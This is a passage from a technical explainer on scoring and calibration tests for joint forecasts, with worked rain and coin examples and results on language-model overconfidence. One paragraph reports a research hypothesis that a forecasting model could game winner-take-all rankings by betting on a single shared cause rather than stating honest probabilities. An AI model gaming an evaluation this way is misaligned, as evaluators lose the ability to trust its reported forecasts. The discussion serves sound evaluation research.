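It also arises in experiments with language models. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked models to match three short exam answers to three writers, one answer each. A model that gets two right must also get the third right, so the only possible totals are 0, 1 and 3. Under random matching, the total has a variance of 1, compared with 2/3 for three independent guesses. Lee therefore tested the totals against chance, because testing the individual matches would have made the evidence look stronger than it was.

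### The hidden coin

When outcomes are related, an honest forecaster can also look worse than a gambler. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives an example in which a hidden fair coin decides the bias of a second coin. If the hidden coin lands heads, every toss of the second coin has a 2/3 chance of heads; otherwise, the chance is 1/3. Three forecasters must state all their probabilities before seeing any tosses. One always says 2/3, another always says 1/3, and the third always says 1/2, which is the correct probability for any single toss.

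| Forecast for every toss | Expected log loss if biased to heads | Expected log loss if biased to tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 1/3 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 1/2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A proper scoring rule guarantees the honest forecaster the best average score. But in each world one of the gamblers does better, and over a long series of tosses that gambler will almost certainly win. A contest that rewards only first place therefore favors betting on the shared cause. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model forecasting the events of 2025 from September 2024, when many of those events depend on the coming US presidential election. The model has a better chance of ranking first if it assumes one result than if it averages over both. They say it is unclear whether current models do this, and recommend testing over several separate periods so that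 no single event determines the ranking.

Calibration tests can go wrong in the same way as the ranking. In the world biased to heads, 200 tosses produce about 133 heads. A test that treats the tosses as independent would put this 4.7 standard errors from the honest forecaster's expected 100, and would reject the one forecaster whose probabilities were right. The gambler who said 2/3 would pass easily. But before anyone knows the bias, any two tosses have a correlation of 1/9. If the test accounts for this correlation, 133 heads is only about one standard error from 100.

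Another example from Paleka and colleagues concerns a papal election with 100 cardinals. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance and is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one wins. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecast is more useful and has a better Brier score (0.0085 compared with 0.0099), but its ECE is worse (about 0.01 compared with 0). Paleka and colleagues conclude that calibration can penalize useful forecasting. This happens partly because all 100 outcomes come from one election. Only one cardinal can win, so the share of winners among the five front-runners must be 0 or 20% and can't match the forecast of 10%. Over many elections, the second forecaster could be perfectly calibrated.

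### Calibration within groups

A model's confidence can be calibrated overall and still mislead anyone who asks about only one subject. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four answers, each with a stated confidence of 0.8. Their true probabilities of being right are 0.6 and 0.7 in one group and 0.9 and 1.0 in the other. These average 0.8, so the model is calibrated overall, but it is overconfident in the first group, where the average is 0.65, and underconfident in the second, where it is 0.95.

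*QA-calibration* requires the stated confidence to match the share of right answers within each group of similar questions and answers. Manggala and colleagues form the groups automatically by converting each question and answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then dividing the space of these lists into regions. Within each group, they replace the model's confidence with the share of right answers at similar confidence levels. On five sets of questions, this improved calibration within groups by around 10–40%. Smaller groups are more relevant to the person asking but contain fewer answers, so the corrections are less reliable. *Multicalibration* similarly requires a forecaster to be calibrated on every group in a large collection of groups that can overlap.

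These tests don't check whether a forecaster understands how two answers are related. If the rain questions are grouped by town, the forecaster who knows the true joint probabilities and the one who assumes independence are both calibrated for town A and for town B. A finer grouping doesn't distinguish the two forecasters either, because their single-question predictions are identical. On days with a weather front, for example, both forecast 0.7, which is too low.

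### Recent results for language models

Language models often fail even these single-question tests. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares six open-weight models before and after *instruction tuning*, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Before tuning, the ECE on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects was between 0.04 and 0.10. After tuning, it was between 0.11 and 0.42 in the usual chat format, although accuracy rose by nearly five percentage points on average.

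Part of the overconfidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. When the researchers attributed the same answer to the model instead of the user, average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher, depending on how they measured it. The effect varied a lot. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, it was under three points when the model stated its confidence in words or as a percentage. Presenting a model's answer as the user's is a simple way to reduce overconfidence, but much of the error remains.

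Overconfidence would be fairly easy to correct if higher confidence went with more right answers. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, looked for this relationship in 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions from up to 20 models. Instruction-tuned models mostly gave one of a few high confidence values, which did not correlate with accuracy. Models trained to reason at length did slightly better. Müller and colleagues warn that the ECE can hide this failure. A model that gives 90% confidence every time and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

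GPT-5.6 Sol came close to this in Lee's matching experiment, which tested six models in July 2026. When the exam answers came without context, its average confidence was 64% and its accuracy was 63%. But across the matching conditions, the correlation between its confidence and its correctness was about −0.02. Three other models tended to be more confident when they were wrong, with correlations between −0.14 and −0.27. Only Claude Fable 5 had a statistically significant positive correlation, at 0.12. It was underconfident on the answers without context, with 67% average confidence and 94% accuracy. The experiment used only three texts, which Lee chose because they defied stereotypes about age, so these results show what is possible but don't measure how common it is.

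Other signals can be more informative than a model's stated confidence. Müller and colleagues sampled ten responses to each prompt and used the share that agreed as the confidence. This measure was well calibrated across models and datasets, but it takes ten times as much computing and would give high confidence to a mistake that the model repeats every time. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) used only one response. It studied small open models on mathematics problems, using the probabilities that a model assigns to each piece of text as it writes. The probabilities of the final answer were badly overconfident, since a wrong answer can follow almost inevitably from faulty reasoning. Averaging the probabilities over the whole response gave a lower ECE. Recalibrating with the same kind of rising curve as CORP often worked with as few as 50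 examples, but a correction learned on one dataset or model didn't always work on another.

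## Scoring a joint prediction

Suppose a language model answers 100 questions and each answer has a 90% chance of being right. The expected number of errors is 10, whether or not the errors are related. If they are independent, the standard deviation is 3, and about one batch in 500 has 20 or more errors. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation is about 13.7. In that case, if the model's error rate varies between batches according to a beta distribution (a standard choice for a varying probability), about 18% of batches have 20 or more errors. Someone deciding whether to rely on all 100 answers needs to know which case applies, but the expected single-question scores are the same in both.

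Weather forecasters face this problem with floods, which can result from several moderate events at once. Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022) therefore developed scores for such combinations in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores*.

### Decisions that depend on several answers

Wen and colleagues describe a service that recommends two films and wants the customer to enjoy at least one. There are two equally common types of customer, and the service can't tell them apart. These are the probabilities that a customer enjoys each film:

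| Film | First type | Second type | Unknown type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Films 3 and 4 have the best single predictions, but a customer of either type has a 13% chance of disliking both. The same customer will almost certainly like at least one of films 1 and 2. A service that multiplies its single predictions would estimate a 75% chance of success for films 1 and 2 and about 85% for films 3 and 4, so it would choose the worse pair.

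Osband and colleagues prove a more extreme result in an appendix. In its simplest case, two yes/no questions always have the same answer, which is yes or no with equal probability. A player guesses both answers and wins a prize of 1 if exactly one guess is right. Guessing yes to one and no to the other always wins. A player who gives each question the correct probability of 0.5 but assumes independence thinks all four pairs of guesses are equally good. If this player picks a pair at random, the expected prize is 0.5, the same as for someone who knows nothing.

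With more questions, the prize is 1 minus the square of the difference between the share of right guesses and the share of wrong ones. The best strategy still earns 1 (for an even number of questions), while random guessing on *n* questions earns 1 − 1/*n* on average, or 0.9 with ten questions. The proof also needs the player to break ties at random, since one who habitually mixed yes and no would win every time. It shows that perfect single predictions can be useless for some decisions, but they are enough for many others, including any where the reward adds up over the questions.

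In the other direction, Wen and colleagues prove that a good joint prediction guarantees good decisions. Suppose that the reward is always between 0 and 1 and depends only on the answers covered by the joint prediction. Someone who chooses the action with the highest expected reward according to the forecast then falls short of the best possible expected reward by at most

√(2 × expected excess joint log score).

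The excess is relative to the best possible prediction from the same training data. The guarantee covers only as many answers as the joint prediction does, so good predictions for pairs don't guarantee a good decision about a batch of 100.

The bound is often loose. In the rain example, the forecaster that treats the two towns as independent has an excess of 0.133 nats, so the bound allows a shortfall of up to 0.52. Suppose this forecaster must choose between 0.15 for certain and a ticket that pays 1 if both towns stay dry. It values the ticket at 0.09 and takes the 0.15, although the ticket is worth 0.20, so the shortfall is only 0.05. To guarantee a shortfall this small for every possible decision, the excess would have to be below 0.00125 nats.

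### The joint log score and the four-cell Brier score

A pair of yes/no questions is equivalent to one question with four possible answers, so the usual scoring rules apply. The *joint log score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the combination that occurred. The *four-cell Brier score* is the sum of the squared differences between the four forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where the combination that occurred is coded as 1 and the other three as 0. Both scores are strictly proper for all four probabilities jointly.

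Here are the scores in the rain example for the forecaster who knows the true joint probabilities and the one who assumes independence:

| Outcome | Probability | Log score, true | Log score, independent | Brier score, true | Brier score, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain in both | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Rain in one | 0.2 | 2.30 | 1.56 | 1.22 | 0.92 |
| Both dry | 0.2 | 1.61 | 2.41 | 1.02 | 1.16 |
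| Expected score | | 1.089 | 1.222 | 0.580 | 0.628 |

The independent forecaster has no excess on either question alone, but on the pair it has an excess log score of about 0.133 nats and an excess Brier score of about 0.048. It scores better than the true probabilities on days when only one town gets rain, so it can also score better overall in a small sample.

The two rules can rank mistakes differently. A third forecaster also gives each town a 0.7 chance of rain but says that the towns always match, with a 0.7 chance that both get rain and a 0.3 chance that both stay dry. Its excess Brier score is 0.04, better than the independent forecaster's. Its expected log score is infinite, because it gives zero probability to rain in only one town, which happens on a fifth of days. The log score is therefore risky for a model that tends to state perfect dependence, unless the tester first moves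 the model's probabilities away from zero.

### Separating single-question errors from dependence errors

To see how much of a joint log score comes from dependence, divide each cell by the product of its row total and column total. This ratio is 1 everywhere under independence. In the true rain table, it is 0.2/0.09, or about 2.2, for two dry towns. The joint excess then splits exactly:

Joint excess = excess on question A + excess on question B + dependence term

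The *dependence term* is the expected value of ln(true ratio / forecast ratio), using the true joint probabilities. If a forecaster assumes independence, the forecast ratio is always 1, so the term equals the *mutual information* between the answers, a standard measure of how much you learn about one answer from knowing the other. In the rain example, this forecaster's dependence term is 0.133 nats, whatever single predictions they make.

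If the single predictions are right, the dependence term is the whole excess, so it can't be negative. It can be negative if the single predictions are wrong. Suppose two forecasters both give each town a 0.9 chance of rain instead of 0.7. One assumes independence, and the other gives 0.85 to rain in both towns and 0.05 to each of the other three outcomes.

| Forecaster | Excess on A and B | Dependence term | Joint excess |
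|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 each, independent | 0 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| 0.9 each, independent | 0.307 | 0.133 | 0.440 |
| 0.9 each, dependent | 0.307 | −0.100 | 0.207 |

The last forecaster's dependence term is better than zero, which is what a forecaster with perfect knowledge would get. Its stated dependence raises the probability of two dry towns from 0.01 to 0.05, which partly offsets its overconfidence about rain. Yet its joint score is worse than that of the first forecaster, who knows nothing about the dependence. A bad joint score therefore doesn't show whether the error is in the single predictions or in the dependence.

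A forecaster can improve its joint score by predicting a dependence that doesn't exist. Suppose the towns are independent, each with a 0.7 chance of rain, and an overconfident forecaster says 0.9 for each. If it correctly assumes independence, its joint excess is 0.307 nats. If it instead gives the cells 0.82, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.02, which have a correlation of 0.11, the excess falls to 0.288. This matters for language models because they are often overconfident. If a model's joint predictions score better than the product of its own single predictions, an evaluator could mistake this hedging for knowledge of how the answers are related.

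The four-cell Brier score splits more simply. It is always the sum of three ordinary Brier scores, for question A, for question B, and for the question "Will the two answers be the same?" In the rain example, the true probability of a match is 0.8, and the independent forecaster gives 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. The squared difference, 0.048, is the independent forecaster's entire excess score.

Wrong single predictions can mislead here too. A forecaster who says 0.9 for each town and assumes independence gives a match a probability of 0.82, which is almost exactly right even though the forecaster is wrong about both the towns and the dependence. It is therefore safer to check the single predictions, and correct them if necessary, before interpreting a joint score.

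### Energy and variogram scores

When the answers are numbers, such as tomorrow's temperatures in two towns, there is no table of cells. A joint log score is still possible if the forecaster gives a formula for the probability density, but many forecasting systems only produce a sample of possible outcomes. The *energy score* works with samples. It takes the average distance from the forecast's sample points to the actual outcome, then subtracts half the average distance between two points drawn independently from the forecast:

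Energy score = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

Here y is the actual outcome, X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, and distance is straight-line distance. Without the subtraction, a forecaster would score best by putting every point near the middle of its distribution. The score is strictly proper. For a single yes/no question it reduces to the Brier score, and Allen and colleagues treat the two as members of one family of scores that differ in how they measure distance.

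The *variogram score* is based on differences between the variables. For temperatures in two towns, it takes the absolute difference raised to a power *p* and compares the actual value with the expected value under the forecast. The score is the square of the gap between these values, summed over all pairs when there are more than two variables. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024) explain in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* that this score is proper because applying any function to both the forecast and the outcome, then using a proper score on the result, is still proper.

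The variogram score isn't strictly proper, however. If a forecast is five degrees too warm in both towns, the error cancels in the difference between them and the score doesn't change. For a pair of yes/no questions, the difference is 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they match, so the variogram score reduces (apart from a constant factor) to the Brier score for the probability that the answers match. A forecaster who swapped the probabilities of "both yes" and "both no" would get the same score.

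Researchers have disagreed about how strongly these scores respond to a wrong correlation. *Discrimination ability of the Energy score* (Pinson and Tastu, 2013) studies forecasts of two jointly normal variables that get everything right except the correlation. In the worst case, where the variables are perfectly correlated but the forecaster treats them as independent, the expected energy score is only 7.4% worse than for the perfect forecast. If the true correlation is 0.8 and the forecaster says 0.4, the penalty is below 2%. The worst-case penalty grows with the number of variables but levels off below 15%.

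They also found that the penalty rises faster for overstating the correlation than for understating it. They point out that this gives forecasters little reason to estimate the real correlation instead of assuming independence.

Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, repeated the study and got the same small percentages, but drew a different conclusion. When the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast used 0.3, the energy score was about 5% worse, the variogram score (with *p* = 1) 25% worse, and the Dawid–Sebastiani score about 175% worse. The Dawid–Sebastiani score uses only the forecast's means, variances and covariances, and is ideal for normal distributions. Ziel and Berk argue that such percentages don't show how well a score separates good forecasts from bad ones, because that depends on how large the average score difference is compared with its random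 variation. The *Diebold–Mariano test* measures this by dividing the average score difference between two forecasters by its standard error.

By this measure, the energy score did nearly as well as the Dawid–Sebastiani score. With 512 forecasts and a true correlation of 0, the energy score's test statistic reached about 4, well past the usual threshold of 1.96, when the forecast correlation was at least 0.4 or at most −0.5. The limits were 0.4 and −0.4 for the Dawid–Sebastiani score, and 0.6 and −0.5 for the variogram score, which did worse.

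Ziel and Berk's argument is convincing, because a percentage depends on where the score's zero is. Adding 10 to every loss would make all the percentages tiny without changing any ranking or test result. But their results don't show that weak dependence is easy to detect, since the statistic reached 4 only when the correlation was wrong by about 0.4 or more.

With more realistic data, the choice of score made a larger difference. Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, fitted eight forecasting models to daily exchange rates, interest rates and commodity prices, with eight variables in each dataset. They let each model in turn generate the "true" outcomes, then counted how often a wrong model got a better score than the true one on a single outcome. When the true model was one whose correlations changed over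 time, they found these error rates:

| Score | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Variogram, *p* = 0.5 | 31–32% |
| Variogram, *p* = 1 | 39–42% |
| Energy | 39–42% |
| Variogram, *p* = 2 | 50–54% |

With *p* = 2, the variogram score was sometimes better for a wrong model than for the true one, even when averaged over 5,000 outcomes, because squaring the differences lets a few extreme values dominate. Yet this score also had by far the largest relative differences between models. Wrong models scored on average 78 times as high as the true one, compared with 1.23 times for the energy score. This supports Ziel and Berk's point about percentages. The error rates don't isolate mistakes about dependence, though, because the wrong models' predictions for single variables also differed from the true model's.

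Pic and colleagues recommend using several scores, knowing which errors each one misses, instead of looking for one that detects every error. For yes/no questions, a tester can easily report the Brier scores for A, for B and for whether the two answers match, alongside the joint log score.

### Scoring the correlations themselves

Another approach is to remove the single predictions from the comparison, as Wang, Sun and Grosse (2020) did in *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty* for models that predict numbers. They first tried the joint log score on random batches of inputs, but it added almost nothing because it depended almost entirely on the quality of the single predictions. Most randomly chosen inputs also had nearly unrelated outcomes, so there was little dependence to predict.

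Their first alternative, the *metacorrelation*, is the correlation between a model's predicted correlations and the true ones across many pairs of inputs. It requires the true correlations, so it works only on artificial data. It also ignores scale, so a model that predicts half of every true correlation has a perfect metacorrelation of 1 even though its joint predictions are wrong.

The second alternative, the *cross-normalized log-likelihood*, works on real data. It keeps a model's predicted correlations but replaces its means and variances with those of a reference model, then computes the joint log score. The models being compared then have the same single predictions, so only their correlations can make their scores differ. Wang and colleagues used batches of five inputs for which the reference model predicted strong correlations, and used each model as the reference in turn. They proved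 that the score reflects the quality of the correlations if the reference model's single predictions are close to the truth. With a poor reference, the score can again mix errors in the correlations with errors in the single predictions.

To check whether these measures matter in practice, they tested them on a task in which a model chooses which extra data to collect to improve its predictions at known test points. Good correlations help the model identify which observations would be informative about those points. On artificial data, performance on this task had a correlation of 0.76 with the metacorrelation.

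They then ranked seven methods by how well they estimated correlations on eight real datasets, from 0 for the best to 6 for the worst. An ensemble of separately trained neural networks had an average rank of 1.91. Dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of one network, came last at 4.73, even though its single predictions had good log scores.

For yes/no questions, one could replace the single predictions with better ones and keep the *odds ratio*, which is the product of the two matching cells divided by the product of the two mixed cells. Unlike a correlation, an odds ratio is compatible with any two probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. The true rain table has an odds ratio of 12. The forecaster who invented a dependence between independent towns has an odds ratio of about 2.6, when the true value is 1. If both single predictions were corrected to 0.7, this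 error would raise the forecaster's score instead of lowering it.

### How many pairs a comparison needs

Weak dependence has only a small effect on the joint score of a pair. Suppose two even-odds questions have answers with a correlation of 0.2. The true cells are 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, compared with 0.25 each under independence. Knowing this improves the expected log score by

0.6 ln(0.3/0.25) + 0.4 ln(0.2/0.25) ≈ 0.020 nats,

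out of a total of 1.386. A forecaster would lose the same amount by saying 0.6 on a single question whose true probability is 0.5.

A test's *power* is the probability that it detects a fault of a given size. To reject independence with 80% power at the usual 5% level, a likelihood-ratio test needs about 7.85/(2 × 0.0201) ≈ 195 independent pairs. The number 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard normal quantiles for a two-sided 5% level and 80% power.

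The Diebold–Mariano test needs about 764 pairs to show that the forecaster who knows the correlation has a better average score. The two answers match 50% of the time if they are independent and 60% of the time if their correlation is 0.2. The two forecasters' average scores are equal when the answers match about 55% of the time, so the Diebold–Mariano test has to distinguish 60% from 55%. That difference is half the one the test of independence has to detect, so the Diebold–Mariano test needs roughly four times as many pairs.

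The same applies to the correlation itself, as these figures for even-odds questions show:

| Correlation | Expected gain (nats) | Pairs to reject independence | Pairs to show a better average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.131 | 30 | 104 |
| 0.2 | 0.020 | 195 | 764 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 780 | 3,100 |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 3,100 | 12,500 |

The smaller numbers in the third column depend on the strong assumption that every pair has the same correlation. If half the pairs had a correlation of 0.2 and the other half −0.2, the answers would match half the time overall, and a test on the pooled pairs would detect no correlation. A forecaster who knew which pairs had which correlation would still gain 0.020 nats per pair, and a comparison of scores could detect that gain.

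Confident answers require more pairs to test. In the example of the 100 answers, each with a 90% chance of being right, a correlation of 0.2 raises the probability that two given answers are both wrong from 1% to 2.8%. Accounting for this correlation improves the expected score by about 0.015 nats per pair, and detecting that improvement takes roughly 1,300 independent pairs. The 100 answers form 4,950 pairs, but these can't replace 1,300 independent ones, because each answer appears in 99 pairs and a single shared source of error can affect all the answers.

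## Testing joint predictions for calibration

As with single predictions, a good average score doesn't prove that joint predictions are calibrated. Let *f* be a joint prediction for two yes/no questions. The forecaster is jointly calibrated if, for every *f* it uses and every combination *c*,

P(*c* occurs | the forecast is *f*) = *f*(*c*).

Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle (2023), in *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions*, call this property auto-calibration. Nobody can improve an auto-calibrated forecast just by transforming it, for example by spreading its probabilities more widely. Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019), in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, call the same property calibration in the strong sense. Their work covers questions with any number of possible answers, so it applies directly to the four cells of a pair.

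Many tests of multi-class forecasts check only the most probable answer and ignore how the remaining probability is divided. Widmann and colleagues give the example of two forecasts for tumour grades 1 to 4, (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3). Both give grade 1 a probability of 0.5, but the combined probability of the two most severe grades is 0.2 in the first forecast and 0.4 in the second.

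Joint calibration doesn't require much knowledge. A forecaster who gives the rain table's probabilities every day is jointly calibrated without knowing anything about the weather front.

### Why binning fails

The obvious test groups similar joint predictions and compares each group with its outcomes. For one question, ten bins of width 0.1 cover every possible forecast. A joint prediction for two questions has three free numbers, and dividing each into steps of 0.1 gives 220 boxes that contain possible forecasts. If 1,000 pairs are spread evenly over these boxes, each box gets four or five pairs, and the observed share of any one combination of outcomes in a box has a standard error of about 0.2. With three questions, there are seven free numbers and 11,440 boxes.

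Widmann and colleagues simulated 10,000 datasets, each with 250 forecasts over ten classes. The simulation-based test of the expected calibration error (ECE) rejected a perfectly calibrated forecaster too often. The ECE's bias also grew with the number of classes, so even calibrated forecasters seemed to have large errors.

Binning can still work if a model uses only a few distinct joint predictions. Otherwise, testers have to check something simpler.

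### Conditions that realistic data can test

Joint calibration implies several weaker conditions, each involving only one number per pair. For example, "both answers are yes" and "exactly one answer is yes" are yes/no events, so every test for single questions applies to them. The forecast probability that exactly one answer is yes is the sum of the probabilities in the two mixed cells. To test a conditional probability, the tester keeps only the pairs in which A turned out yes and compares the forecast probability of B given A with how often B also turned out yes.

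The table shows how the forecaster who assumes independence does on each condition in the rain example. The last column is the approximate number of independent pairs needed to detect the error with 80% power at the 5% level, rounded to the nearest ten.

| Quantity | Independent forecast | Truth | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 0.49 | 0.60 | 160 |
| Both no | 0.09 | 0.20 | 70 |
| Exactly one yes | 0.42 | 0.20 | 40 |
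| B yes, given A yes | 0.70 | 0.86 | 80 |
| B yes, given A no | 0.70 | 0.33 | 40 |
| Covariance | 0 | 0.11 | 30 |

If every pair gets the same forecast and the single predictions are right, all these conditions are equivalent, because any one of them determines all four cells. But their tests differ in statistical power. The error is 0.11 for both "both yes" and "both no", and it is easier to detect when the expected share is 0.09 than when it is 0.49.

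When joint failures are very rare, however, even large relative errors are hard to measure. If a model gives each answer a 0.9 chance of being right and assumes independence, it expects both answers to be wrong in only one pair out of 100. *CopRoute* (Kasa, Kasa and Gupta, 2026) addresses a similar problem in estimating how often several language models all fail on the same query. It divides the observed number of joint failures by the number expected under independence. If there are too few joint failures to estimate this ratio well, it moves the ratio toward 1, its value under independence.

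### The residual-product test

The covariance condition leads to the simplest full test. For each pair, let *a* and *b* be the outcomes, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0, and let *p* and *q* be the forecaster's probabilities of yes. The forecaster's predicted covariance is its probability of "both yes" minus *pq*. The test calculates

*D* = (*a* − *p*)(*b* − *q*) − predicted covariance

for each pair. The two brackets are the *residuals*, the amounts by which the outcomes differ from the forecasts. Their product is positive when both outcomes are above their forecasts or both are below, and negative when one is above and the other below. If the forecaster is jointly calibrated, *D* averages zero in the long run. The test statistic is the average of *D* divided by its standard error:

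Z = average of *D* / (standard deviation of *D* / √*n*)

where *n* is the number of pairs. With enough independent pairs, a value beyond ±1.96 rejects calibration at the 5% level.

Suppose 30 days of rain forecasts match the true frequencies exactly, with 18 days when both towns are wet, 6 when only one is, and 6 when both are dry. With forecasts of 0.7, the residual products are 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, 0.3 × (−0.7) = −0.21 and (−0.7) × (−0.7) = 0.49. Their average is

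(18 × 0.09 − 6 × 0.21 + 6 × 0.49)/30 = 0.11.

The independent forecaster predicts a covariance of 0. Its probabilities imply a standard deviation of 0.21 for the product, so the standard error is 0.21/√30 ≈ 0.038, Z is about 2.9, and the p-value is about 0.004. For the forecaster who gave the true probabilities, the average of *D* is 0.11 − 0.11 = 0. The test also detects overstated dependence. A forecaster who said that the towns always match would predict a covariance of 0.21 and get a Z of about −3, although a single day with rain in only one town would already disprove that forecast.

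Reaching 80% power takes about 7.85 × (0.21/0.11)² ≈ 29 pairs. It would take nearly 200 pairs for questions with the same single predictions but a correlation of 0.2.

The standard deviation can be estimated from the sample or calculated from the forecasts. The sample estimate is unreliable if the largest products are rare, as when a confident model gets both questions in a pair wrong, because a small sample may contain none of them. Calculating it from the forecasts avoids this problem, but the test can then reject a forecaster because *D* varies more than predicted, even if the average of *D* is right.

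As with Spiegelhalter's Z, errors in opposite directions can cancel. If a model predicts a covariance of 0.1 for half the pairs and −0.1 for the other half, but the true covariances have the opposite signs, *D* still averages zero. Testing the two halves separately would reveal the mistake. *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds* (2026) describes another check for weather forecasts, which randomly shuffles the predicted correlations among the forecasts but keeps each forecast's means and variances. If the scores don't get worse, the model's correlations contain no information about individual cases.

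The same work checks covariances through the variance of a combination of variables, here the difference between two pressures. It divides the squared error by the variance the forecast implies, and this ratio should average 1. For the rain questions, the combination could be the number of wet towns. The independent forecaster implies a variance of 0.42, but the true variance is 0.64, so the ratio averages about 1.5.

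When the pair consists of two independent answers to the same question, the covariance condition is part of what Johnson and colleagues call second-order calibration. Correcting this covariance can help an audit find more disagreements. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment with real labels in which forecasts were used to choose 5% of items for an audit. The audit found 46.4 disagreements per 100 audited items with a second-order correction and 30.9 with the comparable first-order correction. It would have found 49.8 with perfect information.

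### Correcting single-question errors first

Wrong single predictions can look like missing dependence. If the true probabilities are *p*\* and *q*\*, the expected residual product is

true covariance + (*p*\* − *p*)(*q*\* − *q*).

Suppose the towns are independent and each has a 0.7 chance of rain, but the forecaster says 0.9 for both. The residual product then averages (−0.2) × (−0.2) = 0.04. With enough pairs, the test rejects the forecast of zero covariance even though zero is correct. If the forecaster's probability is too high for one question and too low for the other, the errors add a negative term to the average, which can hide a real positive covariance.

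The remedy is to recalibrate the single predictions, preferably on separate questions, before testing the dependence. The recalibrated joint prediction can keep the original odds ratio, as described in the previous section. But one correction for all questions can be too coarse. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to every answer and is right 90% of the time in history and 50% of the time in chemistry. With equally many questions in each subject, the model is calibrated overall, so an overall correction changes nothing. Pairs from the same subject will still have an average residual product of 0.04, even if errors within each subject are independent. Recalibrating each subject separately removes this covariance.

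Both results are correct. A forecaster who can't tell the subjects apart should predict a covariance of 0.04 for two questions from the same subject. But a tester who wants to know whether mistakes are correlated among equally hard questions should correct by subject first.

### Rank histograms

A joint weather forecast is often a set of simulated scenarios, each giving a value for every location. Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, test such forecasts by reducing each scenario to one number with a summary function, which they call a pre-rank function. They apply the same function to the actual outcome and record where the result ranks among the scenarios' numbers. If there are 20 scenarios and the forecasts are calibrated, the outcome is equally likely to have any of the 21 possible ranks, so a histogram of the ranks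 over many forecasts is roughly flat.

The summary function determines which errors the histogram can show. The average across locations mainly shows whether the forecasts are too high or too low, and the variance across locations shows whether they vary too much or too little. To test dependence, Allen and colleagues measure how much neighbouring values differ relative to the scenario's overall variation. In simulations with ten variables, this function distinguished forecasts with too much correlation from those with too little and was insensitive to errors in the variances.

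They also tested five-day wind forecasts at 1,056 points in central Europe. The original forecasts were too narrow at individual points, and a standard correction fixed this. But the original forecasts and both corrected sets understated the dependence between neighbouring points, so the corrected forecasts were good for single points but bad jointly.

Their dependence function doesn't work for a single pair. With only two values, the squared difference between neighbours is always the same multiple of the overall variation, so the function equals −2 whenever the values differ and is undefined when they are equal. For two yes/no questions, the tester can instead rank by whether the answers match. Most ranks are then tied, and the method breaks ties at random, so the histogram shows little more than the share of matches.

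Rank histograms are more useful for larger batches of answers. In the previous section's example of 100 answers, the number of errors is a natural summary. If the errors are correlated but the forecaster simulates them as independent, the actual number will often be lower or higher than in almost all the simulated batches, so the histogram will be U-shaped.

### Copula calibration

A *copula* describes the dependence between variables, separately from their individual distributions. *Copula Calibration* (Ziegel and Gneiting, 2013) extends the probability integral transform (PIT) to joint forecasts. The method first computes the probability the forecast gave to every variable being at or below its actual value. This probability isn't uniformly distributed even for a perfect forecaster, so the method converts it using the *Kendall distribution*, which describes how the probability would vary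 if outcomes followed the forecast. The result, the CopPIT, is uniform between 0 and 1 if the forecaster is calibrated.

With yes/no questions, the method has to spread tied values at random over an interval. In the rain example, the independent forecaster's CopPIT value falls between 0 and 0.09 if both towns are dry, between 0.09 and 0.51 if one is wet, and between 0.51 and 1 if both are wet. The width of each interval is the probability the forecaster gave to that result, but the three intervals actually contain 20%, 20% and 60% of days. In a histogram with ten bars, the first bar would contain about 20% of the days instead of 10%.

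The CopPIT isolates errors in dependence only if the single-variable forecasts are calibrated. Ziegel and Gneiting simulated eight forecasters, covering every combination of right and wrong forecasts for the first variable, the second variable and the copula. The standard CopPIT histogram detected errors in the single-variable forecasts as well as in the copula. *Calibrated Multivariate Regression with Localized PIT Mappings* (2024) therefore recommends checking both the CopPIT and each variable's ordinary PIT.

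The method also loses power as the number of variables grows. With many variables, a simulated outcome is rarely below the actual one on all of them, so the initial probability is often close to zero for both good and bad forecasts, as Knüppel and colleagues point out.

### Score-based tests

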